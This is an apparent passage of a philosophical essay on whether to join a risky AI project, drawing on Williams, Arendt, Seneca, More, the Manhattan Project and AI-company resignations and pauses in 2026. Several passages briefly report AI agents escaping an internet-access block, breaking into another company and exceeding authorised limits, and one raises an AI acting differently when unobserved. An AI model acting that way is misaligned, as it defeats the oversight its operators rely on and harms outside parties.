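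The argument explains why George would lose something that better pay can't replace, but it doesn't show that his cause is good. A chemist who had devoted his life to perfecting nerve gas would also damage his integrity by giving it up, and we would still want him to. Williams doesn't claim that integrity settles every case. In his other example, a botanist called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should shoot, and wonders how much it matters that the villagers are standing in front of him.

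Like Jim, the economist could save people who will otherwise die, although she can't see or name them. She also resembles George if, for example, she has spent twenty years campaigning for patients' right to refuse a medical risk, because she would betray that work by exposing 20 million neighbours to a danger they haven't accepted. If she merely feels uneasy about AI, Williams gives her no special reason to decline.

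### Clean hands

The usual reply to someone like Jim is that refusing would be self-indulgent, since nineteen people would die to spare his feelings. Williams admits that this reply is powerful, but he thinks it assumes what it needs to prove. Jim's horror at shooting a villager expresses his belief that it would be wrong, and he doesn't experience it as nausea that he could put up with in a good cause. Calling the belief squeamish doesn't refute it. At most, the accusation can make Jim ask how serious his objection is.

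Some people do deserve the accusation, however, because they care more about their record than about anyone who might get hurt. Williams himself remarks that the villagers quite properly have no interest in Jim's integrity, and the economist's neighbours have none in hers. She could ask whether she would still refuse if nobody would ever know about the offer. If she declines and then warns the neighbours' government, she was probably worried about the neighbours, but if she never thinks about the project again, she was probably worried about herself. Vanity can also lead her to accept, because it is flattering to think of oneself as tough enough to do what more delicate people won't.

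### How virtue ethicists judge an act

Virtue ethicists share Williams's interest in the person who acts, but they also require that person's character to be good, which rules out the man devoted to nerve gas. In Rosalind Hursthouse's definition, the most influential modern one, an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. The word "characteristically" excludes what a good person might do when drunk or exhausted. Hursthouse also makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, in which a virtuous person may decide correctly and yet do something too terrible to call right. Jim's choice may be such a dilemma, and the problem of dirty hands is closely related.

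Motives count, so if the economist reveals the project's risks only because a journalist is about to publish them, she hasn't shown that she is honest. An honest person sees "that would be a lie" as a strong reason in itself not to say something.

For Aristotle, each virtue lies between a fault of excess and a fault of deficiency. Finding the right point takes practical wisdom, which is partly the ability to notice what matters. Suppose two economists read the same test report. One sees that the AI stayed within its instructions for a year. The other notices that every test took place in office hours, with engineers present, and asks what the AI does at night when they have gone home. Both know the same rules, but the second is wiser. Aristotle thought people acquired this kind of judgement through experience, but nobody has much experience of running a health system with a powerful AI. Even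 a hospital administrator who is wise about dealing with ministers may know hardly anything about how the AI will fail.

### The virtues and the job offer

Suppose the economist has not yet signed her contract. She has seen the results of the year of testing and puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%. The government still refuses to consult the neighbours, and her less cautious rival is waiting.

Courage seems to favour accepting. The work will be hard and the public will blame her if it goes wrong, so she may be tempted to decline just to stay out of trouble. Someone in a post can also refuse things that an outsider can't. In 1962 the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov, short of sleep and oxygen, refused to agree to a nuclear strike on American forces, which he could do only because he held a position in a navy that had nuclear weapons. But the economist should be careful about calling herself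 brave, because she would be risking her own reputation, and it takes no courage to risk the neighbours' lives. Declining in public might harm her more than accepting would, if no minister ever hired her again.

Humility seems to favour declining. The economist can't tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk, and she knows that people who want such jobs tend to underestimate the danger. A humble person would also check her belief that she would do better than her rival. But Williams, in a footnote, is suspicious of humility that goes beyond seeing oneself accurately. Without God, he says, such humility can only mean subservience to other people and their projects. If the economist is more careful than her rival, it would be a mistake to pretend otherwise. She also shouldn't defer to the minister about the neighbours just because he is the minister.

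She can be honest whether she accepts or declines. If she accepts, she must tell the public that she thinks there is a 1% chance of a million deaths and that this figure is partly guesswork, even if saying so would frighten patients or embarrass the government. If she declines, she must give her real reason, not an excuse such as wanting more time with her family. She also mustn't exaggerate the danger to make her refusal look nobler, or leave out the 18,000 patients the plan would save.

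Justice is the virtue of giving people what they are due, and the plan clearly fails to do this for the neighbours. The patients have a claim too, and a just person wouldn't dismiss it just because the neighbours' claim is more interesting philosophically. So she has good reason not to authorise the plan as it stands, but she could still join the government to change it, and refuse to sign anything until the neighbours have had their say. To know whether that is brave or naive, she needs to find out ordinary facts, such as whether this minister has ever changed his mind because an adviser objected.

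### Arendt on the lesser evil

After the Second World War, many Germans who had served the Nazi state said they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. They accused those who withdrew from public life of shirking their responsibilities and thinking only of their own souls. This is the accusation of squeamishness again, and the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had reported on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, attacks it in her 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*.

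Arendt grants that staying might have made political sense for people who tried to overthrow Hitler in the early years. But most of those who used the argument were civil servants whose expertise the regime couldn't have done without. They said that when you face two evils you must choose the lesser, and she answers that people who do so "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She adds that the regime relied on this way of thinking. It introduced its measures against the Jews gradually, and people accepted each one on the grounds that refusing to cooperate would make things worse, until nothing worse was possible.

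Officials also said that they had been mere cogs, and that somebody else would have done the same work. Arendt thinks this may be true as a description of a bureaucracy, but a court tries a person, and can ask him why he became a cog or went on being one. She also doesn't accept that these officials simply obeyed. She says an adult who does as his leaders tell him is supporting them, not obeying as a child does, and that leaders would be helpless if enough people withdrew their support.

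A few people who couldn't rebel still refused to take part. Arendt thinks they refused because they asked whether they could go on living with themselves afterwards, not because they had better principles than everyone else. They wouldn't murder, she writes, because they were unwilling to live together with a murderer. This took no special education, only the habit of thinking things over honestly with oneself. Respectable people with firm moral standards were often the first to give in, because they were used to holding on to standards and could exchange one set for another. So Arendt trusts doubters more than people who are sure of their values.

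One weakness of this test is that some people can live with themselves too easily. By Arendt's own account, cruelty troubled Eichmann's conscience but murder did not. Arendt could reply that he never really had the conversation with himself that the test requires. But then the test works only for people who are already fairly thoughtful, and a clear conscience doesn't show that the economist is one of them.

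### A project that isn't criminal

Arendt says most of her argument applies to totalitarian states, where anyone with a public role was implicated in the regime's crimes. The health project is meant to save lives, and it isn't a crime. Health officials choose lesser evils all the time, for instance when they close one ward to keep another open, and nobody thinks they should resign over it. The economist can argue with her minister, publish her objections and leave without risking her life.

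This last difference makes it harder for her to justify refusing. Arendt thinks powerlessness excuses the people who withdrew, because nobody can take responsibility for the world without at least some political power. The economist has some, so if she could win the neighbours a say and declines because she can't be bothered to fight for it, she doesn't have that excuse.

The warning about small steps does carry over. Suppose the economist accepts, and the project starts with a 1% risk. Every few months the minister wants to give the AI another task, first ambulances, then drug purchasing, then staffing. Each extension saves hardly anyone and adds 0.3 percentage points to the risk. If she objects, he will replace her with the rival, who would add 0.5 points. She agrees each time because she believes, correctly, that the rival would do more harm. After the third extension the risk is 1.9%,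 and the expected 19,000 deaths outnumber the 18,000 lives saved. After the tenth it is 4%, and the expected net loss is 22,000 lives. She would never have accepted a 4% risk at the start, but she reaches it by agreeing to one small increase at a time.

She could avoid this by comparing each new plan with what she first agreed to, as well as with what her rival would do. The psychologist Albert Bandura listed comparing oneself with someone worse as one of the ways people switch off their moral standards. People at an AI company can easily fall into this habit too, since there is nearly always a more reckless competitor.

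Arendt was also disturbed by how many of her friends changed their opinions in 1933, before they had much to fear, because they were eager "not to miss the train of History". AI projects are not remotely comparable to Nazism, but people who join them because the technology is coming anyway may be making a similar mistake, which is to treat a project's likely success as evidence that it deserves help.

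### Andy Matuschak's inquiry

Most people who face this choice aren't advising governments. Andy Matuschak is an independent designer who invents software for reading and learning. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he had many ideas for tools using such models, but began to wonder whether he should build them. In his working notes, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, he writes that he wants to see highly capable AI in his lifetime but that it is advancing faster than society can cope with. He also realised that having to avoid these models altogether might more or less mean giving up his career.

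In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) works through the question without committing to any one moral theory. A utilitarian acquaintance told him that he wasn't important enough for his reading tool to speed anything up. Matuschak thinks this is basically right about the direct effect. But young designers admire him and start-ups copy him, so his work could draw talent and money into AI even if the tool itself is harmless. He therefore decided not to publish AI-based work unless he expected a significant social benefit, and to avoid hype when he did publish.

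Much of the essay is about his motives. He noticed that he wanted praise for his work and feared seeming obsolete, and both feelings weakened considerably once he paid attention to them. He was also so afraid of making a harmful choice that he was tempted to avoid AI altogether. He applies Aristotle's idea that courage lies between rashness and cowardice to this fear. He might still decide to abstain, but he didn't want to do so out of fear.

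His most debatable conclusion is that he wouldn't work on self-driving cars for now, despite the number of people who die in road accidents, because the cars could quickly put 2–3% of American workers out of a job. He would change his mind if, for example, the government taxed the cars to support the drivers they replaced. To stop himself from treating people as abstractions, he collects individual stories of how AI has affected them, good and bad. This is humane, but it may mislead him, because a driver who loses his job can describe what happened, while nobody knows which crash a safer car would have spared them. The economist has the same difficulty, since most of her patients will never know that the plan saved them.

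He also treats his feelings as evidence. At first the thought of any AI project made him feel "internally quite contorted". After weeks of reflection he felt calmer, though he still suspected himself of some motivated reasoning. The calm could mean he had found a defensible position, or just that he had got used to the idea. His written commitments are more useful, because he can check his later conduct against them. They include giving the public a way to make him withdraw a tool, and staying out of AI work altogether if he believes it is corrupting him.

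In March 2026 he gave a talk at MIT, *Apps and programming*, about how AI agents that write code could free people from rigid software. He said that the agents had become good enough to write complicated extensions to his word processor without him supervising the code. This doesn't show that he broke his word, since he had called his commitments tentative and may well think that the benefits are large enough. But in 2023 he had also set an especially high bar for associating himself with AI at public events, so it is fair to ask whether the talk met his own standard.

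### Does virtue ethics give an answer?

Critics object that virtue ethics offers too little guidance. Hursthouse replies that every virtue provides an instruction, such as to do what is honest, and every vice a prohibition. These rules exclude quite a lot. The economist may not hide her estimate of the risk, take the post because it makes her feel important, or decline it with a false excuse. But the rules don't settle whether she should take the post.

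The other theories are not much more definite in practice, because consequentialists don't know how large the risk is and deontologists disagree about how many lives would justify imposing it. A virtue ethicist can also deny that there must be a single answer. Two good people might weigh the same facts and choose differently, and perhaps both choices are permissible if neither person has been dishonest, cowardly or unjust.

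A more serious difficulty is that the economist isn't perfectly virtuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, even people who are truly fairly virtuous usually have blind spots. Suppose she knows that she gives way to charming superiors. A perfectly virtuous economist could safely take the job and stand up to the minister, so on Hursthouse's definition it might be right for the real one to take it too, even though she would be foolish to do so. It seems better to ask what a virtuous person who knew the economist's faults would advise. An old friend might tell her to decline and explain her reasons to the neighbours' government, but tell a more stubborn colleague to take the post and sign nothing until the neighbours had agreed.

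## Do people who join in order to reduce the harm succeed?

A friend who tells the economist to take the post and sign nothing until the neighbours agree is assuming that ministers sometimes give way. Suppose the health project will go ahead at a 1% risk whoever holds the post, and she would take it mainly to win the neighbours their reserve of medicines. The reserve would save a net 1,200 lives in expectation: 1,500 neighbours, less 300 patients at home. But suppose her good name also reassures the minister, who gives the AI slightly wider powers and so adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. That costs 1,000 expected lives without the reserve, or 850 with it, since fewer people would then die in a catastrophe. If s is her chance of winning the reserve, joining does good only if

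s × (1,200 − 850) > (1 − s) × 1,000, so s > 1,000 / 1,350, or about 74%.

To judge whether 74% is realistic, she has to look beyond moral theory to what happened to other people who joined something dangerous in order to improve it.

### What would count as success

An insider succeeds if she changes a decision, reveals a danger or stops a project, and if this wouldn't have happened without her. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a company that delays a model after an employee complains might have delayed it anyway.

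The evidence is also lopsided. When an adviser quietly talks a minister out of a bad idea, neither of them has much reason to mention it, but an adviser who fails and resigns in disgust may write an essay about it. Suppose 100 people join harmful projects to improve them, and 20 of them prevent something. If two of the successes and 16 of the failures become public, the success rate among public cases will be 11%, when the true rate is 20%. Other biases make insiders look more successful. Companies advertise their own caution, people who stayed like to remember having made a difference, and employees who gave up don't write essays. Famous cases are therefore a better guide to how insiders succeed or fail than to how often they succeed.

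### Plato and Seneca

Plato visited Syracuse, a Greek city in Sicily, three times. The fullest account of these visits is the *Seventh Letter*, which he supposedly wrote in old age. Scholars disagree about whether it is genuine, and Myles Burnyeat and Michael Frede have argued that it isn't. But a forger writing soon after Plato's death could still have known the main events.

According to the letter, Plato first visited in about 388 BC and won over Dion, a relative of the ruling family, to philosophy. When the young Dionysius II inherited power in 367, Dion begged Plato to come and educate him. Plato hoped to see a ruler govern by philosophy, and he was ashamed to seem like a man who only talked. Within months Dionysius accused Dion of plotting and banished him. He kept Plato in the citadel for a time and then let him go home. Plato returned in 361, partly to help Dion, but Dionysius sold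 Dion's property, and Plato got away only because friends in another city sent a ship. Dion later took Syracuse by force, and a former companion murdered him. There is no record of Plato changing any policy there, and Dionysius, who enjoyed having a famous philosopher at court, seems to have benefited more from the visits than his subjects did.

Seneca did better for a while. He became tutor to the future emperor Nero in AD 49, and when Nero came to power at sixteen, Seneca and Burrus, the commander of the imperial guard, were his two chief advisers. The historian Tacitus says that the two of them prevented killings. Seneca also wrote Nero an essay in praise of mercy. But Nero had his stepbrother poisoned in 55 and his mother killed in 59, and according to Tacitus, Seneca drafted the letter justifying her death to the Senate. By then Seneca was enormously rich, and an enemy had asked how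 a philosopher could make 300 million sesterces in four years. After Burrus died in 62, Seneca asked to retire and offered to give his fortune back, but Nero refused, and three years later he ordered Seneca to kill himself.

If Tacitus is right about the killings, Seneca saved people he could not have saved as a private citizen. But he had influence because Nero was young and Burrus had soldiers, and he lost it as Nero came to need him less. In hindsight, he should probably have left in 58, but it's hard to see how he could have known that then, when he could still hope to restrain Nero.

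### The scientists who built the bomb

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left. He is usually described as the only scientist to do so for moral reasons. His departure didn't slow the work, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons. Glover hoped that a scientist's refusal might make weapons work less respectable, but Rotblat's couldn't have that effect while his colleagues didn't know about it.

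Some of those who stayed tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, proposed demonstrating it in an uninhabited place before international observers, and warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American project, then collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them. The petition is dated 17 July, the day after the Trinity test. Szilard's colleagues sent it through official channels, and Truman apparently did not see it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

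So neither leaving nor staying changed the decision, but scientists who did each later did some good through public work. Scientists from the project helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. Rotblat, who had left, co-founded the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. He and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

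The Manhattan Project scientists had the most power before the bomb worked, when the government still needed them. Rotblat later wrote that the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying after the German threat had gone was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. These colleagues thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test, but by then the government could manage without them.

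### Thomas More's debate

Thomas More wrote about this choice in *Utopia* (1516), shortly before he entered the service of Henry VIII. In Book I, a character called More urges a well-travelled philosopher, Raphael Hythloday, to advise a king. Hythloday says this would waste his time, because kings care more about war than about governing well, and their councillors flatter them. He imagines telling a French king who plans to conquer Italy to stay home and look after France.

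The character More agrees that such a speech would be useless, but he thinks a good adviser works indirectly and tries to make a policy less bad when he can't make it good. He compares giving up to abandoning a ship in a storm because you can't control the wind. Hythloday answers that the adviser will have to approve terrible plans openly, and will look like a traitor if he praises them too faintly. His colleagues will either corrupt him or use his good name to cover their own folly.

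The two disagree mostly about facts. The character More is right if an adviser can object and keep his place; otherwise Hythloday is. The real More rose to be Lord Chancellor, resigned in 1532 as Henry broke with the Pope, and was executed three years later. Objecting should in principle be easier at AI companies, where nobody is executed for it.

### Safety teams and broken promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In February 2026 OpenAI also disbanded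 its smaller Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission of benefiting humanity. Leike's complaint about computing power is more telling than the closures, because OpenAI's promise was public and specific, while members of a closed team may carry on its work elsewhere.

Anthropic made a more important promise when it pledged, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development of its most powerful models if it didn't have adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge, and it no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for this is that a less careful rival would otherwise win the race, and that may be correct. But anyone who had joined Anthropic because of the pledge lost their reason for joining. Carlsmith, who had started there about three months earlier, had at least been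 wary of counting on such sacrifices.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major products, resigned in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that OpenAI looks for problems after release and then improves its safeguards. He says this guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson arguably succeeded at disclosing dangers with every report, but he evidently came to think that disclosure was not enough.

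### Three dismissals

At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and couldn't get the IT department to remove that access.

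OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond anything the three had described in public, but they don't say what it was.

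Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, the dismissals may frighten other employees. If OpenAI keeps its reasons private, a researcher can't know which conversations with outsiders are safe, so she will probably avoid more of them than the rules require.

The three also wrote to OpenAI's safety leaders, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it strongly agreed. In November it signed agreements with four groups of evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them was METR, which Balesni had feared OpenAI would drop. It is unclear how much their request contributed, because OpenAI had said in October that it was already finalising such contracts, and it had also promised independent assessments in an accord with the White House. The blogger Zvi thinks the four groups are well chosen, but argues in *OpenAI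 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September.

### Did insiders cause the pauses?

AI companies did slow down several times in 2026. In August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, after an agent in a training run got round a block on internet access. The company then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

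Employees deserve some of the credit, because they ran the tests and reported the results. But an OpenAI team had also seen trouble in May, and the company carried on. The obvious difference by September was that its agents had broken into another company and the break-in was publicly known. It seems that OpenAI's staff could supply evidence all along, but that it took a public scandal to make the company act on it. The restraint was also fairly brief, since Zvi's *AI #195* lists a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the new models available by 19 November.

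Anthropic's delay is a better candidate for insider influence. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay. If so, somebody must have argued for it. He also calls six weeks very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

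Many of his staff would have been glad to. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates describe colleagues at both companies who no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. Some want to stop training new ones. The article, which appeared six days before Amodei's essay, can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors on 26 October. The debate inside the company may have caused it, or the executives may have decided on their own.

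The date of that document comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, whose author doubts that the delay means much. Outsiders never saw the original training date and won't see the new one. Anthropic kept selling its products on schedule and released two new models ten days before it went public. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day anyway. The blogger accepts that Anthropic delayed something, since lying to investors carries legal risk.

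UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives a reason to take the delay more seriously. Amodei says that dozens of engineers have moved from making the models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 others are following. Outsiders can't check this either, but Anthropic's engineers know whether they have changed jobs and could easily contradict him. Smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the delay.

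### The employees' letter

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that AI might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included senior leaders such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

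An employee's idea reached the people who run the industry within a few months. Wang coined the word "pacing", according to the letter that the three dismissed researchers sent to OpenAI. Amodei put the idea in the title of an essay in September, and Altman agreed with it within hours. On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

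Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, points out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. By then OpenAI had also dismissed Wang. David Sacks, who advises the president on technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. If he is right, the executives may have adopted the idea partly because it suits them. That would make the employees' influence less impressive, though it wouldn't make the idea a bad one.

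Employees can overrule the people in charge. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. They won because the company would have been almost worthless without them. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* made no threats. The employees in 2023 also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a very high price.

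### How insiders' judgement changes

Suppose a safety researcher owns shares worth $4 million and will lose half of them if she leaves this year. She comes to believe that her company should withdraw a model. If she says so publicly but keeps her job, and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $200,000. If she resigns over it and the price falls by the same amount, she loses $2 million in forfeited shares and another $100,000 on the shares she keeps. Her shares therefore give her a modest reason to keep quiet and a much stronger reason to stay. She is likely to look for arguments that she can do more good from the inside, and she will always be able to find some.

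Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, a record according to UA.News. The listing may weaken this bias in time, because employees who can sell their shares depend less on one company. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity, which makes it harder to accuse him of wanting to profit from the company he criticises.

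Colleagues can change an insider's mind more gradually. One researcher, about to join a company's safety team, expected his views to drift towards his colleagues', perhaps without his noticing. He added that this might bring him closer to the truth if they knew more than he did. But opinion in a company can also shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 40 of 100 safety staff think their company reckless, and half of these critics leave each year. After two years, only 10 of the remaining 70 staff, or 14%, are critics. A newcomer will find most of her experienced colleagues fairly comfortable with the company, and may conclude that experience has reassured them.

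Companies also limit what insiders may say. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between signing a promise not to criticise it and risking shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Journalists then revealed the agreements, and OpenAI abandoned them and let him keep the shares. This is one of the clearest successes on record in AI, though he achieved it as he was leaving the company.

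Some of the insiders who spoke to Mills still think their companies' best models are too dangerous to release, though many insiders presumably own valuable shares and work with enthusiasts every day. We can't tell how common this view is from a couple of dozen people who chose to talk to a journalist. But their accounts suggest that an insider may keep her judgement and lose only her willingness to act on it under her own name.

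### Ethics washing

Hythloday's fear that a court will use an honest man's good name to cover its own folly is close to the charge of ethics washing. In Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics*, the philosopher Mich Ciurria quotes a definition of ethics washing by Lisa Herzog and colleagues, under which the ethicists' conclusions also don't significantly affect whether the company adopts the technology. Ciurria thinks that AI companies typically hire ethicists for show, and that they fire the ones who point out major risks.

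The main example is again Timnit Gebru. In 2020 Google asked her and her colleagues to withdraw their paper on large language models or take their names off it. She objected and lost her job, though Google maintained that she had resigned. A couple of months later it dismissed her co-author Margaret Mitchell. The paper didn't change Google's plans, and the company kept building the models, but the dispute drew wide public attention to the paper's concerns.

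Ciurria's general claim is too strong. OpenAI employed Robinson for years while he wrote about the dangers of its products, and no evidence could count against a theory that companies ignore the ethicists they keep and fire the rest. Herzog's definition is more useful because we can ask what a company did differently as a result of a particular ethicist's work.

Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, makes a related charge against philosophers outside the companies. She criticizes longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's distant future should be a top moral priority. She argues that it makes building human-level AI look like a grand act of philanthropy, and so distracts people from harms AI is causing now, such as the exploitation of workers and heavy energy use. She also points out that people who made fortunes in technology fund much of the research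 on longtermism. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received $14 million from Elon Musk and $650 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Money can explain why so many people have heard of an idea, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. Concern about human extinction also doesn't always suit the industry. In 2023 the same institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. Crary also doubts that language models will ever become agents. She thinks agency requires stepping back from an impulse and asking whether to act on it. OpenAI's models may not have done that, but they still planned and carried out a break-in. Her worry about neglected present harms stands whether or not she is right about agents.

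Philosophers who work for AI companies can reply that their conclusions do affect the product. Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help write the document that the company published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. The document concedes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure, which is not what one would expect from hired flatterers. But this only partly answers Herzog's definition, which is about whether the company adopts the technology at all. Philosophers at Anthropic have influenced how Claude behaves, but nobody has shown that they have ever stopped the company from releasing it.

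Amodei claims that people can do good simply by joining for the right reason. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates mention the practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks that even the best practices in the industry are badly inadequate, so persuading every company to copy them achieves too little while Anthropic speeds up the race.

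If Amodei's story is true, these recruits had their influence when they were choosing an employer, before any company could take them for granted. The economist is in that position now, because the minister wants her name on the project. Once he has it, he will need her less, as Nero came to need Seneca less. If she intends to ask for the reserve of medicines, she should do so before she signs the contract. She will also learn more about her chances from his answer than from the fate of Plato.

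## Why might a collaborator come to believe that they alone should steer the AI?

The economist could end up with too much influence, unlike Plato and Seneca, who ended up with too little over the rulers they advised. Suppose the minister agrees to the reserve of medicines, the economist signs the contract, and the health project goes well for two years. The minister is replaced twice in that time. The economist is now the only person in the government who has followed the AI's work from the start, and officials bring her every difficult decision. She may begin to think that the AI is safe only under her control, and that it would be better if nobody could overrule her.

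A collaborator who believed that she alone should steer the AI would want sole control of it, but hardly anyone takes a job like hers for that reason. Pay and group pressure can distort an insider's judgement, but they don't explain why she would want to decide alone. An argument that appeals to conscientious people might explain it, and so might the experience of power, secrecy, and flattery by the AI. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and most of it comes from people in quite different situations.

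### An argument for taking control

A collaborator might reason that a powerful enough AI will decide the future and that somebody is going to control it. She thinks the other candidates are reckless or worse, so she concludes that she should control it herself. Someone who reasons this way can feel that she is accepting a burden rather than pursuing her own gain.

OpenAI's founders used parts of this argument. In May 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, the lab led by Demis Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk as saying in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really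 bad news if the lab won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

OpenAI's founders at first meant to share control. In a November 2015 email, published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024), Altman proposes requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The board would include Musk, Altman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders.

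By 2017, OpenAI's founders had realised they would need billions of dollars, and they began to negotiate over a for-profit company. On paper, Musk asked for temporary control. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board that might grow to sixteen people if it really ended up deciding the fate of the world. He would have a quarter of the influence, and if everyone else the founders had invited was truly against them, he wrote, "we should probably lose".

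Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, didn't believe Musk's control would be temporary. On 20 September they told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. But he had also said that he needed to be chief executive, a job he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. They expected him to keep absolute control as the company made progress, whatever he intended at the time. Musk feared that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied that he had had enough, and in February 2018 he resigned as co-chair.

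The emails are good evidence that someone who fears another person's control of AI may ask for control himself. They are weaker evidence of what Musk wanted, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and did so while he was suing it. Musk cites Brockman's private diary from November 2017 to argue that his co-founders secretly had other plans. OpenAI replies in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk never truly treated it as an independent non-profit and that he used its researchers to help Tesla.

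The other founders had weaknesses too. Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman why he wanted the title of chief executive so much, since his stated reasons kept changing. They admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control. Four months later, Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Eight years later OpenAI's agents were breaking into other companies, but in 2018 anyone who believed Brockman's claim had an excellent reason to want OpenAI to win.

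Altman has since given this way of thinking a name. In a post on 10 April 2026, hours after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he offered an explanation for the "Shakespearean drama" between AI companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic which "makes people do crazy things". By the ring he means "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", not AGI itself. His remedy, according to AIChief's *Sam Altman hits back at incendiary New Yorker amid home attack*, is to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

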